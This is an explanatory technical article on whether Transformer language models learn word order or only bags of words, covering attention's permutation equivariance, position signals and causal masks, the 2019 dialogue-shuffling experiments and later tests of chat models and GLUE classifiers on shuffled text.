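# Do Transformer language models learn word order or only bags of words?

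## What a bag of words is and how a Transformer gets word order

The Transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. It reads a text as a sequence of tokens, each a whole word or a piece of one, and lets every token draw information from other tokens through an operation called attention. Attention by itself ignores the tokens' positions, so word order has to be supplied some other way. A trained model may still make little use of word order. Experiments on small dialogue models in 2019 suggested that these models might learn something close to a bag of words.

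A bag of words records which words occur in a text and how often, but not their order. The sentences "dog bites man." and "man bites dog." have the same bag: one "dog", one "bites", one "man" and one full stop. Any calculation that uses only the bag must give both sentences the same result, although they report different events. The bag omits each participant's thematic role, that is, who bites (the agent) and who is bitten (the patient).

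Single-word counts of this kind are the coarsest description in common use. N-grams, which are runs of n adjacent words, are one step more detailed. Counting pairs of neighbouring words is enough to separate the two sentences, since "dog bites" occurs only in the first. But pairs capture only local order. For example, "the dog that bit the man saw the cat" and "the man saw the dog that bit the cat" contain exactly the same eight pairs, though the dog bites the man in one and the cat in the other. To tell these apart, a model needs longer runs or information about sentence structure, such as which noun is the subject of which verb and which clause belongs to which noun. A model can therefore do better than a bag of words and still miss much of what word order conveys.

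### Kinds of model and ways of measuring them

An autoregressive model, such as GPT, predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked model, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. An encoder-decoder model has an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that uses the encoder's results to write the output token by token. The original Transformer of 2017, a translation system, was an encoder-decoder model.

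Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

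A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) used a probe to predict, from RoBERTa's vectors for two words in a sentence, which word came first. The probe was right about 81% of the time, compared with roughly 50% (chance) for a RoBERTa trained without position information.

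### Three claims under one phrase

"The model only learns a bag of words" can mean that the model's behaviour is order-insensitive, so its output stays nearly the same when the input words are shuffled. It can also mean that the model's activations contain no trace of order, or that nothing in training taught the model to use word order.

A model can contain information about word order without using it. For example, a model that judges film reviews may encode the full word order but not need it, because "dull", "lifeless" and "film" indicate a negative review in any order. Shuffling the words would then leave its answers unchanged, even though a probe could recover their order from its activations. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information. It also doesn't show that the model learned the information in training, since some networks contain position information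 before they are trained.

All three claims must be true in one case, when a network's architecture cannot register word order. Attention without any additions is such an architecture.

### Why bare attention cannot register order

Write a text of n tokens as a matrix X with one row of numbers per token. An attention layer multiplies X by three trained matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for each token:

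Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K, V = XW_V

The score between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by a constant √d, where d is the length of these vectors. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Token i's new vector is then the average of all the values under those weights. In matrix form:

f(X) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here j serves only as a label in a sum, and a sum comes out the same in whatever order one adds the terms. The exact statement uses a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so that PX contains the rows of X in a new order. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the proof, which takes four steps:

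1. Queries, keys and values move with their tokens. Since (PX)W_Q = P(XW_Q), the new queries are PQ, and likewise the new keys are PK and the new values PV.
2. The new scores are (PQ)(PK)ᵀ = P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ, the old scores with rows and columns rearranged.
3. Softmax treats each row separately and does not depend on the order within a row, so the old weights A become PAPᵀ.
4. The output is PAPᵀPV. Because PᵀP is the identity matrix, this equals PAV.

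Hence f(PX) = P f(X). Reordering the input reorders the output vectors in the same way and changes none of them. The name for this property is permutation equivariance. (Papers often write "invariance", which strictly would mean that the output rows do not even move.)

The rest of a Transformer layer also preserves the property f(PX) = P f(X). Feed-forward networks and normalisation handle each token separately, as *SetRank* (2019) points out in a proof for a document-ranking model. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proves the property for a whole Transformer block. Stacking layers preserves it too. If g is a second layer, then g(f(PX)) = g(P f(X)) = P g(f(X)), and the same holds for each further layer.

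If a classifier averages the final vectors into one summary, the average of P f(X) equals the average of f(X), so "dog bites man." and "man bites dog." get identical summaries. A classifier that instead uses the final vector of one special marker token, as BERT does, can't distinguish the two sentences either, because each token's vector depends only on that token and the bag of words around it. Training can't change this, since the proof holds for any values of the weight matrices.

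Such a network can still do much more than count words. For example, it can treat "good" differently when "not" appears anywhere in the text. Yun and colleagues show that Transformers without position information can approximate any continuous permutation-equivariant function on a bounded region of inputs arbitrarily closely, so order is the only thing they cannot represent. Ravishankar and colleagues call masked models of this sort "heavily overparameterised bags-of-words".

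A masked model predicts much worse without position information. If the last word of "dog bites man" is hidden, the model can use only the fact that "dog" and "bites" are somewhere nearby, so it can't tell whether the missing word names the biter or the one bitten. If two words are hidden, it makes the same prediction for both. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained masked models of the RoBERTa type on the Pile, a large collection of English text. Perplexity was 4.06 with learned position vectors and 147.18 without them.

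### Position signals

The usual remedy is to add a position signal to the Transformer, meaning any information about where a token is in the text. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) describes the main kinds as different ways of changing the vectors or scores inside attention.

| Signal | How position enters | Models that use it |
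|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | A fixed vector of sines and cosines for each position, added to the token's vector | The 2017 Transformer |
| Learned absolute | A trained vector for each position, added to the token's vector | BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-3 |
| Relative bias | A trained number for each distance between two tokens, added to their score; large distances share a number | T5 |
| ALiBi | A penalty on the score that grows in proportion to the distance | BLOOM |
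| Rotary | A rotation of query and key by angles proportional to their positions, which makes the score depend on the distance between them | Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 |

The proof no longer applies once absolute position vectors are added, because the same word then gives the first layer a different input at each position. If p₁ is the vector for position 1, and so on, the layer receives dog+p₁, bites+p₂ and man+p₃ for "dog bites man", and man+p₁, bites+p₂ and dog+p₃ for "man bites dog". Attention still treats its input as an unordered collection, but the two collections now differ, and a collection of words with their positions attached fully describes the sentence. Yun and colleagues prove that trainable position vectors remove the restriction, allowing a Transformer to approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain.

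Rotary signals instead enter when the model computes the attention score. In two dimensions, the model rotates the query at position i and the key at position j by angles proportional to their positions. Their dot product then depends on position only through the difference between the two angles, so moving both tokens ten places along doesn't change the score. In larger vectors, the model rotates each successive pair of numbers at its own speed. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) describes rotary encoding as the dominant method in frontier language models.

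### What the causal mask adds

Autoregressive models also get information about word order from the causal mask, although it was not designed for that purpose. A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token, so the mask in each attention layer sets the weights on all later tokens to zero. Token i then averages only over tokens 1 to i. This breaks step 3 of the proof, because the set of tokens included in each row's softmax now depends on the row's position, and the mask does not move when the tokens are reordered.

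How far this gets the model depends on the number of layers. Take the two example sentences with no position signal. In the first layer the tokens draw on the following words:

| Token | In "dog bites man." | In "man bites dog." |
|---|---|---|
| dog | dog | man, bites, dog |
| bites | dog, bites | man, bites |
| man | dog, bites, man | man |
| . | dog, bites, man, . | man, bites, dog, . |

The last row holds the same four tokens on both sides. The full stop's query is also the same, so its attention weights and output are identical for both sentences. A one-layer model therefore makes the same predictions after the full stop in either case. Its output at any point depends on the current token and on which tokens came before it, but not on the order of those earlier tokens.

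A second layer changes this, because the full stop now averages over the first layer's outputs, and those for "dog", "bites" and "man" come from different prefixes in the two sentences. Suppose "dog" has the value 1 and every other token 0, and each layer only takes the plain average of everything up to and including the current token. The first layer produces 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for "dog bites man." and 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4 for "man bites dog.", so the full stop has the same value, 1/4, in both. The second layer averages all four outputs, which gives the full stop 25/48 (about 0.52) in the first sentence, where "dog" comes early, and 7/48 (about 0.15) in the second.

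Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, makes the same argument with the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). Irie traces the result to a 2019 paper in which he and three co-authors tested models of 12, 24 and 42 layers without position signals and found that they worked well. Much of the later literature credits the discovery to work from 2022.

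Different contexts can produce different outputs, but they don't always, and on some inputs the mask provides no information about position. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that if every token of the input is the same word, a model without position signals gives the same output at every position. This is because attention takes an average, and the average of identical values is the same however many there are.

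One distinctive token at the start is enough to avoid this, and many models put a start marker there. In a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues, one attention head weights all available tokens equally, and the value is 1 for the start marker and 0 for every other token. The head's output at position t is therefore 1/t, like the 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 in the calculation above, where "dog" played the marker's role. The feed-forward network can convert 1/t into t. From the second layer on, the query at position t can contain (1, −t) and the key at position i can contain (i, 1). Their dot product is i − t, the distance between the two tokens. A causal model without any position signal can therefore imitate both absolute and relative signals.

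### What models trained without position signals learn

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them. In their main experiment, the best-known test of this, Haviv and colleagues trained autoregressive models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on the Pile. The largest model without position signals reached a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for the same architecture with learned position vectors, 12.93 with sinusoidal ones and 12.51 with ALiBi. The model without signals came last in every comparison, but it did not collapse as the masked model did.

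They then used a probe to try to recover each token's position from inside the network. It failed at the bottom of the network, but succeeded to some extent after four layers, and by the middle layers did about as well as in the model with learned position vectors. To check whether order mattered to the predictions, they picked a single token in a text, shuffled everything before it and measured the loss on that token. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. If the loss is in bits, which fits the model's overall perplexity, this is like going from choosing among 16 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 2,000. So the model's predictions depended on the order of the context, but not necessarily on the absolute positions that the probe recovered. Relative distance, or which words are next to each other, would explain the increase equally well.

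Some artificial tasks give clearer evidence because they can't be solved without information about order. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained six-layer causal models without position signals to write strings of up to 16 digits backwards. The models got more than 90% of the test cases right, which would be impossible if they had only a bag of digits. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, reversing and addition. On most of these tasks, the models were near perfect at the lengths they had trained on, with or without position signals. On longer sequences, the model without position signals matched or beat the best of the others, and its attention patterns were most similar to those of a model with T5's relative position bias.

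Zuo and colleagues also suggest that the position information lies in how similar the vectors are to each other. Under a causal mask, the vectors at neighbouring positions are averages over nearly the same tokens, so they resemble each other more than distant ones do. The researchers counted how often, for a given token, the nearer of two earlier tokens had the more similar vector. The share was about half for the raw token vectors, as expected by chance. After one attention layer, it was 97% or more in networks with random weights and between 80 and 95% in trained ones. Position information can arise without any training, so a probe that finds order in a causal model may be detecting a by-product of the mask.

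However, the signal is weaker later in the text, because the step from 1 to 1/2 is large and the step from 1/1000 to 1/1001 is tiny. Several results fit that pattern. The probe of Haviv and colleagues became less accurate further into the text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports a test using training data in which the position of the useful information was biased. Models with sinusoidal or rotary signals could learn a bias toward either end of the sequence, while a model with only the mask could learn one toward the beginning. The paper concludes that the mask favours early positions but is not a full position encoding, whatever the weights constructed by Kazemnejad and colleagues could do in principle.

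Position signals also make training easier. Gelberg and colleagues compared models of half a billion parameters and found that those without position signals had worse perplexity throughout training than those with rotary signals. They argue that all token vectors are nearly alike at the start, which makes attention nearly uniform, so a preference for particular positions develops only slowly. Later in training, the rest of the network can evidently take over the signal's role. When they trained a rotary model on 14 billion tokens, removed the signal and trained it on 2 billion more, it caught up with the model that had kept the signal. Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, could also do without its rotary signal after retraining on 20 billion tokens, a small fraction of its original training data.

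In ordinary autoregressive models, the mask and the position signal both provide information about position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, examined three models with rotary signals, which should convey only the distances between tokens, but found that attention also varied with absolute position. They removed the mask from the trained models and measured how much of this variation disappeared. At the first five positions, where the variation was strongest, the mask accounted for 80% of it in Qwen-2.5-3B, 62% in Llama-3.2-3B and 49% in Mistral-7B. Beyond the first 25 tokens, attention varied little with absolute position.

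Some recent large models have dropped explicit position signals and get order from another kind of layer. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi (2026), has no position signal anywhere; Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, knows of no earlier frontier-level model built this way. Of its 93 layers, 69 are recurrent layers, which process the text token by token and update a running memory, so order is built into them. The other 24 are attention layers over the whole text. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a mixture can let attention layers without a position signal detect the distance between tokens. In a layer that averages over only the last 64 tokens, neighbouring outputs share 63 of their terms, outputs two places apart share 62, and so on, so the overlap reflects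 their distance anywhere in the text. With plain averaging over everything so far, the outputs at positions 990 and 1,000 share 99% of their terms and are hard to tell apart. The researchers found the same effect of distance in trained models of up to 350 million parameters, including ones with Kimi K3's type of recurrent layer.

Every language model in normal use has access to word order through a position signal, a causal mask or a recurrent layer, but it may not use it. The theorem that a Transformer with position vectors can approximate any function of a sequence also covers functions that ignore order, which a network can compute by giving the position vectors no weight. Training favors whatever reduces the error on its data. If a bag of words is enough for that, nothing in the architecture makes the model use word order, and only experiments on a particular trained model can show whether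 it does.

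## The 2019 dialogue experiments behind the claim

The suggestion that Transformers might learn something like a bag of words comes from a short paper about chatbots, *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019). Dialogue models of the time gave dull replies and drifted off topic, and a common guess was that they made poor use of the earlier conversation. To test this, the researchers trained models on ordinary dialogues, damaged the earlier part of each test dialogue, and measured how much worse the models then predicted the next reply. Khandelwal and colleagues had used similar perturbations in 2018 to study how recurrent language models use earlier text.

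The argument's premise is that if destroying a kind of information hardly changes a model's predictions, the model makes little use of that information.

### How the test worked

All were encoder-decoder models, with the conversation so far as input and the reply as output. Two were recurrent networks, which rely on a running memory of the text. One of these also had an attention mechanism, which gave its decoder access to the individual words of the history. The third model was a small Transformer. The researchers trained each model separately on four datasets:

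- DailyDialog, about 13,000 everyday conversations
- Persona Chat, about 10,900 chats between crowdworkers who each played a made-up character
- MutualFriends, about 11,000 conversations in which two partners work out which friend they have in common
- bAbI dialogue, about 1,000 computer-generated conversations about booking a restaurant

They applied ten perturbations, one at a time and only at test time. Five changed whole utterances (single speaker turns): shuffling them, reversing their order, deleting the first, deleting the last, and deleting all but the last. The other five changed the words within every utterance: shuffling them, reversing them, deleting 30% at random, deleting all nouns, and deleting all verbs. They measured how much perplexity on the real reply rose, averaged over five training runs.

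In one example, a shop assistant's "Good afternoon! Can I help you?" became "I afternoon help you Good?! Can". The rest of the conversation, about a silk coat, was just as scrambled, but the model, which was the recurrent network with attention and not the Transformer, still replied "How much is it?"

### What they found

The table gives the original perplexity and the rise under four of the perturbations, for the plain recurrent network and the Transformer.

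| Dataset | Model | Original perplexity | Words shuffled | Nouns deleted | Utterances shuffled | Only last utterance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | Recurrent | 32.90 | 3.37 | 1.06 | 3.35 | 1.70 |
| DailyDialog | Transformer | 28.73 | 0.15 | 2.60 | 0.82 | 3.28 |
| Persona Chat | Recurrent | 43.24 | 1.29 | 0.75 | 6.29 | 3.27 |
| Persona Chat | Transformer | 40.78 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.22 | 1.90 |
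| MutualFriends | Recurrent | 14.17 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| MutualFriends | Transformer | 10.63 | 0.07 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 20.11 |
| bAbI | Recurrent | 1.28 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 43.61 | 1.31 |
| bAbI | Transformer | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 4.06 |

Word shuffling barely affected the Transformer on any dataset. On DailyDialog, its perplexity rose by half a percent, compared with 10% for the plain recurrent network. Deleting the nouns raised the Transformer's perplexity by 2.60 points, so its predictions did depend on which words the history contained. Sankar and colleagues inferred from this pattern that Transformers "could be learning bag-of-words like representations". They made this cautious remark in a list of four observations and did not include it in the abstract.

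Even at face value, the results fit one bag of words per utterance, with some information about the order of the utterances, better than a single bag for the whole conversation. The word shuffle kept every word inside its own utterance. When the researchers shuffled the utterances instead, the Transformer's perplexity rose on all four datasets, whereas a model using a single bag would have made the same predictions as before.

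The perplexity rise of 0.38 on bAbI is also larger than it looks. The inverse of perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct tokens. Shuffling the utterances on bAbI lowered this mean from 93% to 69% for the Transformer. Shuffling the words on DailyDialog lowered it from 3.48% to 3.46%. The recurrent networks had much larger drops on the shuffled bAbI utterances, from 78% to 2% for the plain one and about as much for the one with attention, whose perplexity rose by 41.21.

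### Four explanations for a model that doesn't react

A model may appear unaffected by shuffling because it ignores order, because the task doesn't require order, because the original order can be inferred from the words, or because the measure is too coarse to detect the effect. Only the first explanation supports the bag-of-words reading, and the premise of the 2019 paper does not account for the other three.

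There is good evidence that predicting DailyDialog replies needs little word order. With the words of the history shuffled, the Transformer had a perplexity of 28.88, still better than either recurrent network on intact text (32.90 without attention, 29.65 with it). Many replies also fit almost any conversation. Zhou, Li and Li (2021) point out in *Learning from Perturbations* that dialogue models favour generic replies such as "I don't know" partly because these are common in the training data. If a model already gives such a reply a high probability, shuffling the history need not change its prediction.

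In some tasks even a perfect reader should ignore order. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, built tasks of this kind on purpose. They split instructions into pieces that a simulated user reveals one turn at a time. In one arithmetic problem, one piece gives the number of snowballs a boy makes in an hour and another gives the number that melt, and it doesn't matter which comes first. The piece stating the overall goal always stayed at the front. As a check, they shuffled the rest and kept an instruction only if average performance stayed at or above 80% of the score on the original wording. (The 15 models they tested did 39% worse when the pieces arrived over several turns, but this was not an effect of order. With the same pieces in a single message they kept 95% of their original performance.)

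The words can also reveal their original order. "I afternoon help you Good?! Can" has only one sensible arrangement, and a model that could work it out would be insensitive to shuffling even though it relied on word order internally. That seems far-fetched for a two-layer network trained on 13,000 dialogues, but not for a large modern model. On bAbI, word order adds little information because a program wrote the sentences from fixed templates, and the words in a sentence are usually enough to identify its template. Shuffling them reduced even the recurrent networks' performance very little.

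Perplexity is an average over all the tokens of the reply, and most of those tokens depend little on the history. The decoder receives the real reply's earlier words in their proper order, so after "How much is" it can predict "it" without any information from the conversation. A rise from 28.73 to 28.88 would result if shuffling halved the probability of about one token in 130 and left the others unchanged. If those few tokens were the ones that showed who did what to whom, a serious misreading would barely affect the average. *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues, 2020) also cites several studies in which perplexity correlated only very weakly with human judgements of a conversation.

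Perplexity's insensitivity as a measure can't fully explain the DailyDialog result, because the same model's perplexity did rise when the nouns were deleted. The evidence from Persona Chat is weaker. Deleting every noun raised the Transformer's perplexity of about 41 by 0.32, and deleting everything but the last utterance raised it by 1.90. A model that uses so little of the history in any form will not react much to a change in its word order, so the 0.01 figure for Persona Chat is less informative than the 0.15 for DailyDialog.

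In the most likely account, which combines two of the explanations, the small Transformer ended up not using word order because doing so had little benefit on these datasets. The result would then apply to this model and its training data together, not to Transformers in general.

### Does a stronger reaction mean better understanding?

Sankar and colleagues treat higher sensitivity as better. They suggest that recurrent models "could be modeling conversation dynamics better than transformers" because shuffling the utterances raises their perplexity more. Their own bAbI results make this doubtful. Shuffling the utterances raised the plain recurrent network's perplexity by 43.61, but deleting all except the last raised it by only 1.31. The network did far worse with the shuffled history than with the last utterance alone, even though the shuffled history includes that utterance. The pattern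 is milder on Persona Chat, where reversing the utterances raised perplexity by 13.11 and keeping only the last raised it by 3.27.

Part of this could be because the network really uses order. A recurrent network may treat the last utterance as the one to answer, and shuffling usually puts the wrong utterance there. But deleting the last utterance also leaves the wrong one at the end, and that worsened the score by only 4.28 on bAbI. Much of the damage therefore looks like fragility. The network had been trained only on conversations that followed a rigid script, and its running memory became unreliable on a sequence unlike any of them.

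Retraining is one way to tell whether a model does worse on shuffled text because information is lost or because the input is unfamiliar. Saleh and colleagues shuffled the utterances within each DailyDialog conversation, trained new models on the result and tested them on normal conversations. The "reply" in the training data was just another utterance from the same conversation, so these models had never learned to reply to anything. They still did almost as well as models trained on intact dialogues. Shuffling the training data raised the perplexity of a small two-layer Transformer from 29.3 to 30.8, and that of a plain recurrent network from 27.2 to 29.0. The perplexity of a recurrent network with attention rose more, from 26.0 to 28.8.

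The researchers conclude that dialogue models fail to exploit the turn-taking structure of conversation. Another possible explanation is that turn order helps little in predicting the words of a DailyDialog reply, because a model can pick up the topic and general style from the conversation in any order. After retraining, the plain recurrent network lost only slightly more performance than the Transformer. In the 2019 test, it had reacted to shuffled utterances about four times as strongly as the Transformer, which again suggests that unfamiliar input accounted for much of the difference. The comparison is loose because the retrained models also encountered an order that was unfamiliar to them, the normal one.

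Researchers can also train for sensitivity directly. Zhou and colleagues rewarded a model for giving a reply a higher probability after the real history than after a damaged one, and penalised it when the two probabilities were close. Generic replies get little reward because they are about equally likely after either history. With this training, a Transformer's average rise in perplexity under perturbation went from 2.71 to 3.69 on DailyDialog. The spread between training runs was larger than that difference, and the perturbations included deletions and replacements as well as shuffling. If the effect is real, it shows that a model's reaction to damaged history depends partly on its training objective. That reaction would then be a poor test of understanding for any model rewarded for it.

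### Larger and pretrained dialogue models

The Transformer in the 2019 experiments was small, with two layers, two attention heads and vectors of 300 numbers, because a version closer to the original translation model overfitted all four datasets. It had no pretraining and learned English only from between 1,000 and 13,000 dialogues. Only the encoder received shuffled text. The decoder still received the reply in its normal order, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model used word order in the text it was generating.

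He and Liu (2019), in *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, repeated the word-level test on a much larger Transformer, with six encoder and six decoder layers, 16 attention heads and vectors of 1,024 numbers. They trained one version on dialogues alone. They pretrained another on 100 million sentences of news to produce the next sentence from the preceding ones, and then fine-tuned it on dialogues. The effect of shuffling the words can be compared with the effect of deleting 30% of them. The first three rows of the table are for DailyDialog; the last figure seems to come from news text.

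| Transformer | Rise in perplexity, words shuffled | Rise in perplexity, 30% of words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, dialogues only (Sankar and colleagues) | 0.5% | 4% |
| Six layers, dialogues only (He and Liu) | 12% | 28% |
| Six layers, pretrained and fine-tuned (He and Liu) | 41% | 64% |
| Six layers, pretrained only (He and Liu) | 110% | 105% |

Shuffling did about an eighth as much harm as deletion in the small model, but slightly more harm than deletion in the pretrained model before fine-tuning. He and Liu describe their perturbation as shuffling the words of the context, which may mean that words also moved between utterances. That would make it harsher than the 2019 version and could explain part of the jump from 0.5% to 12%, but not the differences among their own models, since they applied the same perturbation to all of them.

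The kind of pretraining also mattered. After fine-tuning, shuffling had less effect on a model pretrained to fill in gaps within single sentences (24%), a task that never required earlier sentences, than on the one pretrained to continue a text (41%). Fine-tuning on dialogues appears to have reduced the use of context. When the researchers mixed news text back in during fine-tuning, the effect of shuffling rose from 41% to 60%. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, all the effects were smaller, at 4% for the model trained only on dialogues and 17% for the pretrained and fine-tuned one.

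A larger Transformer of the same general design did not show the near-total insensitivity to word order found in the 2019 paper, even on the same dataset. More training text increased the sensitivity further. Some of this sensitivity may be fragility, as with the recurrent networks. But the more sensitive pretrained models also predicted much better, with a perplexity of 11.54 on intact DailyDialog conversations, against 24.83 without pretraining.

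### Shuffled turns in later chat models

Tests of modern chat models mostly shuffle whole turns and look at the answers, not the perplexity. Shuffling turns can change the right answer, a difficulty that the 2019 design avoided. For example, if a shuffle moves "How old is he?" from after a question about Alex to after a question about Bob, "he" now refers to Bob. A model that reads carefully should therefore change its answer after some shuffles and keep it after others.

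In *MORTAR*, Guo, Aleti and colleagues (2024) built a testing method around this distinction, which they later extended to GPT-5. They took 500 conversations in which one person asks another about a story, gave the chat models the story, and then shuffled, deleted or repeated the questions. A language model wrote out each question's full meaning in the old context and in the new one. The chat model's answer should have stayed the same if the two versions matched and changed if they didn't.

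GPT-5 got 5.8% of the questions wrong in their original order and failed 20.7% of the checks after the perturbations. The smallest of the eight models, Qwen2 with half a billion parameters, had rates of 42.4% and 52.6%. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the second includes comparisons between several answers to the same question. Hand-checking confirmed only 75.8% of a sample of 120 detected failures, and many of the false alarms were correct answers that were too long.

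About 43% of GPT-5's detected failures depended on the rule that an answer should change when the context changes the question. The share was 8% for the smallest model, and GPT-5 also had about twice as many such failures in absolute numbers. GPT-5 thus often gave the original answer when the preceding questions no longer supported it.

The setup offers a possible explanation for this other than insensitivity to order. GPT-5 was given the whole story, and in a story with one main character it is easy to guess who "he" is without the earlier questions. A stronger model would guess right more often and so fail this check more often. The automatic judgement that a question had changed its meaning was also wrong about a fifth of the time. Shuffling also did not stand out among the perturbations. Conversations with only shuffling accounted for roughly 17% of GPT-5's detected failures, and those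 with only repeated questions accounted for roughly 16%.

Turn order also matters when a chat model learns from conversations. For *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on 10,000 dialogues after swapping or shuffling the question-and-answer pairs. The model became worse at connecting its answers to earlier turns, mainly on the fifth of dialogues whose later turns depended most on earlier ones. This fits the explanation that order matters to the extent that the task needs it.

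Random variation between runs also complicates any such test on current models. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) reordered the turns of synthetic dialogues for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, two models available in May 2026. In 8.5 to 18.5% of cases, the answer was not the same under every ordering. They left this result out of their main findings because their scoring methods gave conflicting results. On other dialogues, language models used as judges flagged changes of content in 50 to 85% of cases, but agreement between two such judges was only modest.

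A control they ran on a different task shows how much of such a figure can be noise. When they reordered the passages of evidence attached to medical questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers varied on 20% of the questions. When they sent the same passages six times in the same order, its answers still varied on 11%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 21% and 15%. The order of the passages made some difference to both models, although it had no bearing on the correct answer.

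## Classifiers that keep their answer when the sentence is shuffled

In 2020 and 2021, several research groups found that BERT, RoBERTa and similar masked Transformers, all much larger than the 2019 dialogue model, also kept most of their answers when words were shuffled. These models had learned from large amounts of ordinary text before researchers fine-tuned them to sort texts into two or three classes. At the time they were the best systems on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests, and several had outscored the human baseline. The shuffling results raised the suspicion that a model could score this well on GLUE with little more than a bag of words.

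### How many answers survive

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a variant called ALBERT on six GLUE tasks with two possible answers each. They kept only the test examples that a model had answered correctly, with equal numbers of each answer, and shuffled the words of one sentence per example. Accuracy therefore started at 100%. They reasoned that if a task strictly required an orderly sentence, accuracy would fall to 50%, which is chance. Their sensitivity score measures how much of that distance a model fell:

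s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50)

Here p is the accuracy after shuffling. A score of s = 0 means that the model kept every answer, and s = 1 means that accuracy fell to chance. When models judged whether two Quora questions had the same meaning, p was 83.19, so s = (100 − 83.19)/50 = 0.34. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Task | What the model decides | Answers kept, words shuffled | Sensitivity | Answers kept, three-word runs shuffled | Answers kept, two nouns swapped |
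|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 0.99 | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| RTE | Does one text imply the other? | 75.7% | 0.49 | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 0.34 | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 0.32 | 89.4% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | Is a film review favourable? | 84.0% | 0.32 | 90.6% | 97.8% |
| QNLI | Does a passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 0.21 | 95.3% | 94.3% |

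On every task except CoLA, the models kept between 75 and 90% of their correct answers when the words were shuffled. These percentages somewhat overstate how insensitive the models were to word order. In the tasks that compare two texts, half of the correct answers are "no", which is also a sensible answer for a scrambled sentence. A model that answered "no" to every scrambled question would therefore still score 50%. But to reach 83% on the Quora pairs, the models must also have kept at least two thirds of their "yes" answers, so they were still largely insensitive to word order.

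On CoLA, the models called most of the shuffled sentences ungrammatical, with an average confidence of 95%. That answer was marked wrong for the half of the examples that had been grammatical before shuffling and right for the rest, so the accuracy of about 50% did not come from guessing. These classifiers started from the same pretrained models as the others, so those models can evidently be fine-tuned to detect scrambled word order when a task requires it.

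Swapping two nouns is a harder test because the sentence often stays grammatical while its meaning changes. One swap turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" In another example, a passage said how long a man named Phillips had managed the Apollo programme. RoBERTa was 99% confident that this passage answered the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" But some of the other unchanged answers were right. A film review's verdict rarely depends on which of two nouns comes first, so a careful reader would also keep nearly every answer on the film reviews in SST-2.

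Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, used a harsher shuffle that left no two neighbouring words together in their original order. RoBERTa still gave its original answer on 79 to 88% of the examples in five datasets. It was also about 95% confident on average when the researchers sorted the words of one sentence alphabetically in a task with three possible answers.

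### What the classifiers used instead

For film reviews, a single word was often enough to predict the sentiment. Pham and colleagues took the reviews that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in all of five shuffles and estimated which word mattered most to each decision by hiding words and measuring the change in confidence. The review was favourable in all 174 cases where a dictionary listed that word as positive, and unfavourable in 119 of the 126 cases where it listed the word as negative. The sample was biased towards this result because it excluded reviews that RoBERTa had mislabelled in any shuffle.

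RoBERTa compared questions with passages by matching words. It has 144 attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel within each of its 12 layers. The researchers found 15 heads that linked similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed", wherever they stood. Switching off these heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 76%, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97%. The larger drop shows that the model's decisions depended on this matching, which attention patterns alone would not have shown.

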